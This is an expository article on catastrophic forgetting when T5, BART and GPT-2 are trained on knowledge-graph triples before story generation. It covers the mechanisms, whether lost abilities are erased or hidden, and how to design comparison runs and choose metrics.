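# Catastrophic forgetting when language models are fine-tuned on knowledge-graph triples, and its effect on text generation

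## Pretrained models, knowledge graphs and forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of existing abilities when it is trained on new data. Knowledge graphs are a popular source of new knowledge for language models. They store facts as three-part statements, or triples, such as (telephone, UsedFor, communication). Since about 2019, researchers have trained language models on millions of these triples, hoping the models would write more sensible stories or answer more questions. This training can also damage the models' existing abilities, and the damage can show in the text they generate.

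### Encoder-decoder models and their pretraining

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, networks in which each layer recomputes the representation of every token as a weighted average over other tokens. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (Johnson and Hyland-Wood, 2024) sorts them by structure. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, turn text into vectors and suit classification. Decoder-only models, such as the GPT family, predict each token from the ones before it, so they can generate text. Encoder-decoder (or sequence-to-sequence) models have both parts. The encoder turns the whole input into one vector per token, using context on both sides, and the decoder produces the output one token at a time from those vectors and the tokens it has already produced.

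The two best-known encoder-decoder models are Google's T5 and Facebook's BART. Both were pretrained, which means they first went through a long stage of training on ordinary, unlabelled text. Their main pretraining task was text infilling, in which the model learns to restore spans that have been removed from a text.

To pretrain T5, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) dropped 15% of the tokens at random from C4, about 750 gigabytes of cleaned English web pages, and trained the model to restore them. In the example from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" loses "for inviting" and "last". A distinct placeholder fills each gap, and the decoder has to output the missing words, with each span preceded by its placeholder. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points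 out that T5.1.1, a later version pretrained only on infilling, had never seen an input without placeholders or been trained to output an ordinary sentence. Such a model starts a new task with a great deal of knowledge about how language fits together but very little practice in writing it.

BART's decoder got more practice than T5's at generating full text, because it had to reproduce the whole original document, while T5's decoder supplies only the missing pieces. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) replaced each missing span with a single mask whatever its length, and sometimes inserted a mask where nothing was missing, so the model also had to predict how many tokens belonged there. For the large version, they masked 30% of the tokens in each document and shuffled its sentences.

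The training signal is the same for both models. Cross-entropy loss measures how little probability the model gave to the correct output:

loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the input, yₜ is the correct token at position t, and the sum runs over the output. A correct token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. During training, the decoder continues from the correct earlier tokens, even where its own guess would have been wrong. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network, to lower the loss on the current examples. The formula has no term for text from an earlier training stage.

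Fine-tuning means continuing this process from the pretrained weights, usually on a much smaller dataset for one task. Raffel and colleagues also trained the same network on each task from scratch, which gives a rough idea of how much pretraining contributes and so how much fine-tuning could lose. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, the pretrained model matched the reference answer exactly 80.9% of the time and the unpretrained one 50.3%. On English-to-French translation, which has a very large training set, the pretrained model scored 39.82 and the unpretrained one 39.77. Pretraining matters most where task data are scarce, and story datasets tend to be small.

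### Triples and the three main graphs

A triple is one fact in a knowledge graph, written as head, relation and tail. Heads and tails are the points of the graph, and relations are the labelled links between them. Most of the triples used in this research come from three graphs, which hold very different kinds of fact.

ConceptNet covers the everyday meanings of words. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, built it from crowdsourced statements, online games, the dictionary site Wiktionary and other sources. It has over 21 million links in many languages and a core set of 36 relations. A typical entry is (telephone, UsedFor, communication). Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, counted 3.4 million English triples in a later release and found that 90% of them recorded word relationships, such as synonyms and categories, rather than common sense.

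*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) is a knowledge graph of events and what follows from them. Crowdworkers read some 24,000 short event descriptions and wrote what a person involved probably intended, needed, felt or did next. Their answers produced 877,108 if-then triples with nine relations, such as (PersonX pays PersonY a compliment, xIntent, to be nice), where xIntent marks the motive of the person acting. The phrases average 2.7 words. Hwang and colleagues later enlarged the graph to 1.33 million triples and 23 relations, including a selected part of ConceptNet.

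Wikidata, a knowledge graph edited by volunteers, records facts about named people, places and works. In *SKILL*, Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained T5 on a snapshot of 35.7 million Wikidata triples, such as (Pulp Fiction, award received, Palme d'Or).

Most story generators use ConceptNet or ATOMIC. According to the survey *Open-world Story Generation with Structured Knowledge Enhancement* (2022), commonsense facts introduce fewer irrelevant details into a story than finer-grained knowledge does, and ATOMIC represents causes and effects explicitly, which helps keep a plot coherent. Wikidata is better suited to factual question answering.

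### Training in two stages

Researchers usually start with a pretrained model (the original model) and train it further on triples or on text made from them (triple training). They then fine-tune the result for a downstream task, such as writing stories or answering questions.

In *A Knowledge-Enhanced Pretraining Model for Commonsense Story Generation*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained the small version of GPT-2 in two stages. GPT-2 has only a decoder, but the two stages work the same way for T5 and BART. In the first stage, a template turned each knowledge-graph triple into a plain sentence, so the ConceptNet triple (cross street, Causes, accident) became something like "cross street causes accident". The model trained on about 1.2 million such sentences from ConceptNet and ATOMIC with the ordinary next-token loss. In the second stage, they fine-tuned the model on ROCStories, a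 collection of 98,162 five-sentence stories, to continue a story from its opening sentence, with a side task of telling real stories from scrambled ones. The aim is for the model to use the knowledge from the triples in its stories, for example by being more likely to mention a car after someone steps into the road.

Triples can be turned into infilling tasks for an encoder-decoder model. Moiseev and colleagues gave T5 "Pulp Fiction, award received" followed by a mask and trained it to output "Palme d'Or".

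Guan and colleagues had three objections to systems that leave the graph as it is and look facts up while the model writes. Events in a story rarely match the wording of entries in the graph. Following chains of several triples through a large graph is slow. Most triples never appear in the story data, so a system that learns only from matched pairs of story and triple never uses them. Training on the triples directly avoids the matching problem and uses every fact. The finished model runs without a graph to search or a retrieval system to maintain, and Moiseev and colleagues stress that the facts add no overhead at that point.

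Training puts the facts into the same weights that hold the model's other abilities, which both teams tried to protect. Guan and colleagues wrote full sentences partly to avoid damaging the grammatical knowledge GPT-2 already had, while Moiseev and colleagues made half of their training data ordinary web text to keep the model's language understanding from degrading.

### When completing triples is the goal

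*COMET* resembles only the first half of this procedure, so its results may not apply to the whole. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) trained a pretrained GPT model to produce the tail of a triple from the head and the relation. For example, given "take a nap" and Causes, the model should produce "have energy". Only the tokens of the tail count towards the loss. The aim was to extend knowledge graphs automatically, and the model did this well. Human judges accepted 77.5% of its top answers for ATOMIC, compared with 86.2% of ATOMIC's own human-written triples, and 91.7% of its top answers for ConceptNet.

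Pretraining gave COMET a better starting point. With ten candidate answers per question, judges accepted 56% from the pretrained version and 50% from an identical network that began with random weights. But COMET doesn't need to keep general skills, such as summarising newspaper articles, after fine-tuning. In 2020, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned BART in the same way and beat GPT-3, then the largest language model, by about 12 points on commonsense completions with over 430 times fewer parameters. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), West, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained a later COMET on triples that GPT-3 had written. They treat the result as a deliberately specialised model, different in type from a general one.

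Losing general abilities does little harm if a specialized model is used only for its specialty. Developers have used COMET to help plot stories, for example, by querying it for likely causes and effects. The loss starts to matter when someone fine-tunes such a model to write the stories itself. COMET's high scores don't show how well it would do this, because they measure only the completion of triples.

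### Where the idea of catastrophic forgetting comes from

The problem is older than language models. In the 1980s, connectionist researchers, who modelled the mind with small neural networks, knew that new learning disturbed old learning but generally thought the effect was mild. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff in 1990, showed that it could be severe. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the best-known experiment. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that involve adding two. Accuracy on the first set fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15.

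People forget less abruptly than neural networks do. In a 1959 study that McCloskey and Cohen used for comparison, volunteers learned a list of word pairs, then a second list that paired the same first words with new ones, and they forgot the original pairs only gradually. French attributes the difference to the networks' single set of shared weights, which also lets them generalise.

French's review describes two later findings that are relevant to language models. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network could often relearn very quickly what it had apparently lost, so some forgetting is shallow, though later work found cases where it was not. The second stage of triple training, which returns to ordinary prose, might therefore repair part of the damage from the first. McRae and Hetherington found that interference disappeared when they first trained the network on a random sample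 from a highly regular domain and then taught it new items from the same domain. This protection depended on the new material resembling the old, so pretraining on billions of words may not protect a model when it is trained on triples such as (cross street, Causes, accident), which do not look much like pretraining text.

Scale alone has not solved the problem. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely unable to learn one thing after another as humans do. For language models, "catastrophic forgetting" also covers partial losses, which are much less severe than the total collapse in the addition experiment.

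### Three outcomes that look alike

If the story model from the running example is no better than one that was not trained on triples, three things could have gone wrong, and papers do not always distinguish them.

Fine-tuning on triples may cause a model to lose general abilities it learned from its pretraining text, such as grammar, handling long passages, or anything else the triples don't exercise. To detect this loss, researchers have to compare the triple-trained model with the original on ordinary text, ideally before any fine-tuning for stories.

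Alternatively, the model may have learned the injected facts and then forgotten them during story fine-tuning. Guan and colleagues tested what remained using ConceptNet triples held back from training. For each triple, they wrote one sentence in the wording used during triple training, one with a synonym for the relation and one with a wrong relation. They then checked whether the model gave the wrong sentence the lowest probability. The finished story model did so 67.1% of the time, against 48.1% for the same model without triple training and 33.3% for chance. So some of what the model learned from the triples survived story fine-tuning. Because the test triples were new to the model, the result reflects a sense of how the relations work and does not show how many individual facts remained. The comparison also omits the model as it stood between the two stages, so the size of any loss is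 unknown.

Finally, a model may keep the facts in its weights but not use them in the downstream task, which strictly speaking is not forgetting. Moiseev and colleagues trained a large T5 on a graph of 134,741 triples about films for about 380 passes, then fine-tuned it to answer questions without access to the graph. Exact-match accuracy rose from 24.5% to 71.5% on questions that needed a single triple, such as which films an actor appears in. It rose only from 32.7% to 33.6% on questions that needed two triples in a row, such as who directed the films that a given person wrote. If the model could chain its facts and its errors on the two steps were independent, 71% accuracy per step would give roughly 51% on these questions. Moiseev and colleagues suspect that training on one triple at a time does not teach the model how the graph fits together. Protecting the model's older abilities would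 not have helped with the two-triple questions.

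## Why training on triples erodes general ability

Nothing in the training signal rewards a model for keeping its old abilities while it learns triples. At each step, gradient descent estimates how the loss on the current batch would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the triple loss

A weight adjusted during training on triples may also help the model keep track of characters in a story, but the update doesn't take this into account because the batch contains no stories. Johnson and Hyland-Wood describe this as the underlying cause of forgetting in fine-tuned language models generally. How much a model forgets depends on the new data, and triples are unusual data.

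### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and pretraining has left both at 0. Its loss on ordinary text is

L_old = ½(10a² + 0.1b²)

and its loss on triples is

L_new = ½((a − 1)² + (b − 1)²).

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. The loss on ordinary text is a hundred times more sensitive to a than to b. The loss on triples is equally sensitive to both and is lowest when both equal 1.

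At the start, the old loss is 0 and the new loss is 1. The new loss has a slope of −1 for each weight, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step moves both weights to 0.1. They stay equal throughout training because the factors of 10 and 0.1 appear only in the old loss. When both reach 0.5, the new loss has fallen to 0.25 and the old loss has risen to 1.26. When training converges, both weights are 1, the new loss is 0 and the old loss is 5.05, of which 5.00 comes from a and 0.05 from b.

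Changing b alone would have halved the new loss while raising the old loss by only 0.05. Gradient descent on triples cannot identify this update, because finding the weight that ordinary text depends on requires the old loss.

Most of the damage also comes late, as training removes the last errors on the triples. The first tenth of the path lowers the new loss by 0.19 and raises the old loss by 0.05, while the last tenth lowers the new loss by 0.01 and raises the old loss by 0.96. The early steps do little damage because pretraining left the model at a minimum of the old loss, where the curve is nearly flat.

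A real network has millions of weights, many of which resemble b, so it can often learn new facts with little forgetting. Models trained close to capacity have less room for new facts and forget more.

### Why a new fact disturbs old ones

Even with room to spare, facts share weights. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out the consequences in a small model of factual memory. Each fact has a key, a vector that stands for the question. A weight matrix W turns the key k into a hidden state, h = Wk, and an output layer reads the answer from that state. One training step on a new fact changes W, and this moves the hidden state of an old fact by

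−learning rate × (k_new · k_old) × error_new

The dot product measures how much the two keys overlap, and error_new is the slope of the loss with respect to the new fact's hidden state. If the keys don't overlap, the update leaves the old fact's hidden state unchanged. Otherwise, the update shifts it in the direction that lowers the loss on the new fact, regardless of the old fact's answer, which isn't in the formula.

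When many new facts share part of their keys and their answers come from one region of the vocabulary, the small shifts they cause in the old hidden states add up, and all those states move together towards the new answers. If the shifts pointed in different directions, most of them would cancel.

Triples seem likely to meet both conditions. Palit and colleagues trained their networks on invented biographies written in fixed templates, such as "The hometown of [name] is [city]", and each of these sentences is in effect a triple. Commonsense graphs are even more repetitive, with the enlarged version of ATOMIC averaging about 58,000 triples per relation. But the old knowledge in Palit and colleagues' experiments was also factual, so the results don't show how much the same shift would disturb storytelling or grammar.

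### What is unusual about triples

One of COMET's training examples from ATOMIC is the event "PersonX goes to the mall", the relation xIntent and the target "to buy clothes". T5 and BART, by contrast, learned from web pages, books and articles. Zhou, Le Bras and Choi (2023), in *Commonsense Knowledge Transfer for Pre-trained Language Models*, blame this "domain discrepancy" for catastrophic forgetting, and report that T5 became worse at commonsense tests after infilling training on triples. They didn't vary the features of triples one at a time, so their result doesn't show which feature does the harm, though other experiments give some idea.

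The best evidence comes from models that keep using the output format of their fine-tuning task when given other tasks. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of mT5, a multilingual relative of T5, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering only "True" or "False". After 300 steps, the model also gave one of these two words in reply to 90% of general-knowledge questions, even though the prompt included an example of a proper answer. After 500 steps, it did so for more than 99% of requests to translate English into German. Asked to summarise a news report about Lewis Hamilton winning the Italian Grand Prix, a model trained this way wrote "True".

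Wang and colleagues then shuffled the labels at random, so the model could learn only the format. At the start of training, the updates from the shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction as those from the real data, but by step 400 they had little in common. The model had learned the format of an answer first and what makes it correct afterwards. The answer to every triple is a short phrase, so a decoder trained on triples will probably learn that format just as quickly. This is an extrapolation, because phrases vary far more than two labels do.

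Length is part of format, and the evidence that models learn it from fine-tuning data is mixed. *LongWriter* (2024) fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter model GLM-4-9B on three datasets that differed in the length of their longest answers. The resulting models could write at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, in proportion to the longest answers in their training data. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) fine-tuned the wordy model Phi-3-mini on human-written answers to shorten its replies, but they grew by about a quarter relative to the target length. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning disrupted the model's ability to judge when to stop. Neither study used triples. If triple training does make a model terse, fine-tuning on complete stories should undo much of the effect, because the stories supply a new target length.

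Training on triples also rewards stock phrases and clipped grammar. Bosselut and colleagues report that when COMET completed unseen ATOMIC events, fewer than 10% of the tails it generated were absent from the training data. Some repetition is reasonable, since "to be helpful" is a plausible motive for many actions. The clipped grammar appears in the ConceptNet training data, which include (doctor, CapableOf, save person life), and the model trained on them completed "sit down, MotivatedByGoal" with "you be tire" and "earth, HasA" with "many plant". The evaluators marked both as plausible, which is fair for a knowledge graph but would be a poor standard for a story. These results measure only triple completion, and it is conjecture that the habits carry over into prose.

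Bosselut and colleagues added each ATOMIC relation label, such as xIntent, to the vocabulary as a new token with a random starting vector, so the pretrained network had to learn its meaning from scratch. In *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) tested T5 with both these labels and English phrases, wording xIntent as "Because of [event], PersonX wanted". The English version needed roughly a tenth as many examples, but the overall pattern of weight changes was similar. The labels therefore slow learning without clearly moving the model further from its starting point, although one would expect them to force larger weight changes than English phrases do.

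Finally, a model writing a story has to remember who is in the room and what happened two paragraphs ago, and triples are too short to train this skill. No experiment discussed here isolates the effect, but the location of the weight changes makes it plausible. Da and colleagues found that T5 changed most in the later layers of its decoder, and more in the attention weights than in the feedforward layers that are thought to store facts. Attention also lets a decoder refer back to earlier text. The study used small training sets, with at most 300 triples per relation, and did not test the model on long passages.

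The same experiments suggest why fine-tuning first changes how the model expresses knowledge. Human judges accepted 75.7% of the largest T5's completions after it was trained on three examples per relation (69 in total), compared with 86.4% after training on the full graph. So few examples can't have taught the model much about the world. Da and colleagues conclude that it already had most of the knowledge and was learning how to state it as a triple. This is a problem for anyone who wants a better storyteller, because the decoder first learns a format that stories don't need.

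### Whether a wider gap does more damage

A model seems likely to forget more when its new training data differ more from the old. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in Llama-2-7B. After tuning on a general set of instructions, the model scored 40.53% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Further training on a second instruction set lowered the score to 33.46%, while training instead on a more distant dataset, built for simplifying sentences, lowered it to 23.31%. The models that forgot more also had slightly sharper loss surfaces, meaning that small changes to their weights raised the loss more. But the comparison covered only three models, and Li and colleagues themselves ranked how far the datasets were from one another.

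The theoretical analysis in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) suggests that interference is worst when two tasks are moderately similar, rather than when they are furthest apart. Such tasks rely on the same internal features but use them differently. Very similar tasks use the features in the same way, and very different tasks use separate ones. Triples seem to be an intermediate case because they put everyday English words in an arrangement that prose never uses. Training on them therefore probably activates many of the features that prose depends on and changes them.

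A more direct test, on BERT, doesn't favour the simple domain-gap explanation. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) trained BERT to restore the hidden object of a fact, given either in a bare template sentence, such as "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm", or in the more detailed natural passage from which the fact came. They then measured BERT's loss on its original task of filling in masked words in general text. Training on the templates raised the loss by 36% after one pass and 156% after ten. Training on the natural passages raised it more, by 49% and 184%.

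Wallat and colleagues attribute the difference to the additional facts in the passages, which compete for the model's limited capacity. Alternatively, natural sentences in the input may offer little protection when the model still has to predict the same narrow set of names and places, as it did in both runs. Either way, rewriting triples as fluent text can't be relied on to solve the problem by itself.

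Model architecture may matter too. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023), the encoder-decoder model mT0 forgot more than the decoder-only BLOOMZ over a series of instruction-tuning stages. I expect T5 to behave more like its descendant mT0, but one comparison between two model families is weak evidence.

### Erased or hidden

A model that answers "True" to every question may still contain the knowledge needed to answer correctly, in which case a little work might bring its abilities back. If training has overwritten the weights that held those abilities, the model will have to relearn them.

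In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that forgets has lost the facts or only the ability to produce them. They pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. At each checkpoint they retrained a copy of the model for one pass on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so the retraining could not have taught the model the test answers. Yet accuracy returned to nearly 100% at the early checkpoints and was still 96% at the last. The model had kept the facts but lost the ability to produce them in response to a question.

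They found something similar in a real model. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an obedient agent cut its score on a safety test from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99%. Even retraining may be unnecessary, since Palit and colleagues cite work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) in which a different prompt was enough to restore lost capabilities.

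Because a decoder builds each token on the ones before it, a small early error can make an ability look completely lost. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) traces some forgetting to changes in the output layer that spoil the first few tokens, after which the rest of the text goes wrong. Retraining only the output layer on 50 to 100 examples can then be enough to recover the ability. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) found a related difference in classifiers. Including even a few old examples in the training data kept the internal features of pretrained networks nearly intact, but the output layer needed many more to keep working.

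Some forgetting is deeper. Palit and colleagues pretrained a transformer on two groups of biographies, then trained it on new people whose answers overlapped with only one of the groups. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered without any further exposure to the old facts, and then slowly declined. The collapse came from the common shift described above, and subtracting that shift from the model's outputs restored almost perfect recall of the old facts. The slow decline came from small changes specific to each fact, which accumulated during training and could not be corrected this way. A short run on triples would therefore mostly hide old knowledge, while a long one would also gradually erase it.

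Whether the hidden part comes back by itself depends on the new facts. When Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on arbitrary facts that assigned invented people to random cities and employers, recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered as the model learned the new ones. When they trained it on facts about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. The kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift kept helping with the new facts and training never reversed it. Removing a single direction from each weight update still restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction had no effect.

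Commonsense triples resemble the products much more than the invented people. For example, knowing that something is a telephone strongly suggests that it is used for communication. Researchers want a model to learn this kind of regularity, but it may also keep the older knowledge hidden. Nobody has run this experiment with ConceptNet or ATOMIC as the new data, so the parallel is a guess, though it would be easy to test.

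Facts that a model loses in fine-tuning may not all be recoverable. Wallat and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer questions by picking out spans of a passage, then trained a new output layer on each layer of the network to see which facts remained. On average, 55% of the facts that could be retrieved from at least one layer of the original model could no longer be retrieved from any layer. A different wording of the test might have recovered some of them, but damage to the original output layer can't explain the whole loss.

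For a story generator, fine-tuning on ROCStories should restore full sentences and normal grammar. It can do much less for abilities that a five-sentence story hardly uses, such as staying consistent over several pages. Even where the model can recover an ability, forgetting may still do harm, because a model that has to relearn prose from a small story dataset learns less from it about writing stories. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier studies in which keeping a model close to its pretrained state improved fine-tuning results, and infers that forgetting makes a model harder to fine-tune.

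## Measuring the loss: comparison runs and metrics

A model may write worse stories after training on triples for reasons other than the triples themselves. Any further training changes the weights, and two runs that differ only in their random seed give different scores. Researchers need comparison models to separate these causes, and they have to plan for them before training starts because some require as much compute as the experiment itself.

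### Four runs from one starting point

The smallest design that answers the main questions has four runs. They all start from the same original model and end with identical fine-tuning on the downstream task, and differ only in the stage between.

| Run | Training before the downstream task |
|---|---|
| Direct run | None |
| Text run | Ordinary text, in the same amount as the triple run |
| Triple run | Triples, without protection |
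| Protected run | Triples, with a safeguard against forgetting |

The gap between the direct run and the text run measures the effect of extra training itself, which can be small. When Zhou and colleagues gave T5 more text infilling, its scores rose by less than half a point on each of six commonsense tests. The gap between the text run and the triple run measures the effect of replacing text with triples, so it is the relevant gap for forgetting. Guan and colleagues had no text run. They compared their story model with a copy that skipped triple training, so part of the difference they found could come from longer training on short English sentences, regardless of their content.

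The protected run has to beat the triple run to show that the safeguard helped, and the text run to show that the triples added anything. The text run is hard to beat when the safeguard consists of mixing in ordinary text, because that text may improve a model without any help from the graph. Moiseev and colleagues, for example, trained a control on extra web text.

Comparison runs need a definition of "the same amount" of training. *Pre-training Text-to-Text Transformers for Concept-centric Common Sense* (2020) trained copies of T5 for the same number of steps, one on ordinary infilling and the others on new commonsense tasks. Matching steps is a good start, but researchers should also report the number of tokens, because a batch of triples contains far fewer words than a batch of web pages. If the text run uses mostly fiction, it also trains the model in storytelling, and the comparison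 will overstate the harm done by triples.

Each experiment should be repeated with several random seeds. Zhou and colleagues used three, and the standard deviation of plain T5's scores ranged from 0.08 points on one test to 1.0 on another. If two models each have a standard deviation of 1.0 and three seeds, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(1/3 + 1/3), or about 0.8, so a one-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. Triple training should be repeated with different seeds as well as fine-tuning, because three fine-tuning runs from a single triple-trained model don't measure how much the triple training itself varies.

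### What to test, and when

Researchers can't tell from the finished model's scores alone whether it has lost an ability, lost a fact, or failed to use a fact it has. They therefore also need to test the original model and the model between the two training stages.

Measuring loss on ordinary text takes the least compute of any test of general ability, and it needs no further fine-tuning. For T5, every model gets the same unseen passages with the same spans masked. Some passages should be long, to test how well the models remember earlier paragraphs.

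The same kind of score can test coherence. Guan and colleagues took true five-sentence stories and made four altered copies of each by swapping neighbouring sentences. They then counted how often the model gave the true story the highest probability of the five, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. Another version of the test compared a true story with nine copies that had the wrong opening sentence. They ran both tests on finished story models, but researchers could also run them between the stages, where damage from triples would be easier to see.

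General benchmarks, such as question answering or summarisation, can supplement the loss on ordinary text but not replace it. Older models like T5 need some fine-tuning before they can attempt most of these benchmarks, and that fine-tuning may repair the damage being measured.

Wallat and colleagues tested recall of the injected facts with LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Rocks are ___", with the answer "solid". LAMA has 12,514 items from ConceptNet and 34,017 covering 41 factual relations. Each answer is a single token, so LAMA can't test ATOMIC phrases like "to be nice". In earlier work that they review, BERT gave inconsistent answers to paraphrases of the same fact. It also tended to predict French citizenship for people with French-sounding names, so it could be right without having learned the fact. A good recall test therefore uses several wordings and compares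 the result with the original model's score.

These tests together give a rough diagnosis:

- If the loss on ordinary text rises more in the triple run than in the text run, triple training has damaged general ability.
- If recall is high between the stages and low at the end, the downstream fine-tuning has displaced the facts.
- If recall is still high at the end but the stories are no better, the model is probably not using the facts.

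None of these results shows whether an ability is erased or only hidden. Distinguishing the two requires a relearning test like the one Zheng and colleagues ran.

The downstream task needs testing with both the full training set and small subsets of it. Zhou and colleagues argue that a few labelled examples can teach a model what the task is but not the commonsense knowledge behind it, so any such knowledge it shows must come from earlier training. Their improvements over T5 were larger with few examples, as were those in *Pre-training Text-to-Text Transformers for Concept-centric Common Sense*. Likewise, fine-tuning on 90,000 stories may repair most of the damage from triple training, while fine-tuning on 900 may not. All four runs should use the same subsets so that the choice of examples doesn't add noise.

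### Metrics for generated text

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(loss / T)

The loss is the cross-entropy loss used in training, and T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text, not how well it writes. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned GPT-2 had a much better perplexity than the same network without pretraining (7.96 against 11.82), yet more of its stories contained repetition (29% against 23%). Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way.

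Four common metrics compare the output with a reference text written by a person:

- **BLEU** is the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n words) that also occur in the reference. A word counts only as often as the reference contains it, and outputs shorter than the reference lose points. BLEU-2 and higher versions average over several lengths of n-gram.
- **ROUGE-L** finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of this series by the length of the output (precision) and of the reference (recall), then combines the two.
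- **METEOR** matches single words, accepts synonyms and shared stems, gives recall more weight than precision, and takes off points when the matches are scattered.
- **CIDEr** gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the whole set of references. Its designers meant it for image captions, where each picture has several references.

All four metrics work badly when there are many good answers. Guan and colleagues call BLEU usually inappropriate for stories because the dataset contains only one of many plausible continuations, and they report it only for one- and two-word runs because longer ones give extremely low scores. METEOR's synonym matching helps when two writers describe the same event in different words, but not when they invent different events. CIDEr may do worse, since it gives more weight to names and unusual details, where two good stories differ most.

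Two other metrics need no reference. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in the generated text divided by the total number of n-grams. Repetition-n is the percentage of outputs that contain some n-gram more than once.

Suppose a story begins "Tom slipped on the ice", and the human-written continuation is "he went to the hospital and the doctor set his arm". One model writes "tom went to the park and tom went to the park", and another writes "a neighbour drove him to a clinic for an x-ray".

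The park output has 11 words and so 10 two-word runs. Six are different (tom went, went to, to the, the park, park and, and tom), so its distinct-2 is 6/10, or 0.60. The first four of these occur twice. The output also contains "tom went to the" and "went to the park" twice each, so it counts towards repetition-4. The clinic output has nine two-word runs, all different, so its distinct-2 is 1.00 and it does not count towards repetition-4.

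| Metric | Park output | Clinic output |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Repeats a four-word run | Yes | No |

If both sentences came from the same model, its distinct-2 would be 15/19, or 0.79, and its repetition-4 would be 50%. The park output scores much higher on BLEU and ROUGE-L because it happens to share "went to the", "and" and another "the" with the reference, while the clinic output shares only "to".

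Distinct-n and repetition-n score this pair correctly, but they don't measure whether text makes sense. The clinic sentence written backwards would also score 1.00 on distinct-2. Distinct-n tends to fall as the amount of text grows, because common phrases recur, so a model whose outputs have become shorter can look more varied than it is. Comparisons therefore need outputs of similar length and number.

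Triple coverage is the average number of knowledge-graph triples whose head and tail both appear in a story, whether or not the story expresses the relation between them. "Communication was so bad that he threw the telephone away" would match (telephone, UsedFor, communication), though the story doesn't use that fact. Training on triples teaches a model to put heads and tails near each other, so coverage can rise without the plot improving.

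Human preference comes closest to measuring what researchers want to know. For each comparison, Guan and colleagues showed crowdworkers 200 pairs of stories and asked which was more grammatical and which was more logical. Three judges rated each pair, and the majority vote decided. Agreement was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) between 0.29 and 0.49. The continuations averaged only 50 tokens, too short to show a loss of coherence over several pages.

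### Losses that averages hide

An average score can hold steady while a model gains some answers and loses others. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis by Design*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2-7B on 39,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 46.2% to 39.7%. They also counted the problems it had solved before fine-tuning but failed afterwards, which came to 9.1%.

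The 9.1% must be a share of all the problems, because 9.1% of the 46.2% solved originally is only 4.2 points, too little to explain a fall of 6.5. About 2.6% of problems must therefore have gone from wrong to right. The model lost about a fifth of the problems it could originally solve, which is worse than the 6.5-point drop suggests.

A model can also start getting some problems wrong while its average accuracy rises. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.55% to 78.01%, but 2.5% of problems went from right to wrong.

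One MATH problem that the model got wrong only after fine-tuning gives a function for which f(x + y) = f(x)f(y) and f(2) = 9, and asks for f(5). The original model recognised the function as exponential and correctly answered 243. The fine-tuned model worked out f(4) = 81, divided by f(2), mistook the result for f(3) and answered 81. Xu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning suppressed the model's tendency to use background knowledge.

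Some of these changes are random variation rather than forgetting, because a model that is unsure of an answer may get it right in one run and wrong in the next. The text run, or a run with a second seed, gives a baseline for this variation. Xu and colleagues report no such baseline, so some of the 9.1% may be random variation.

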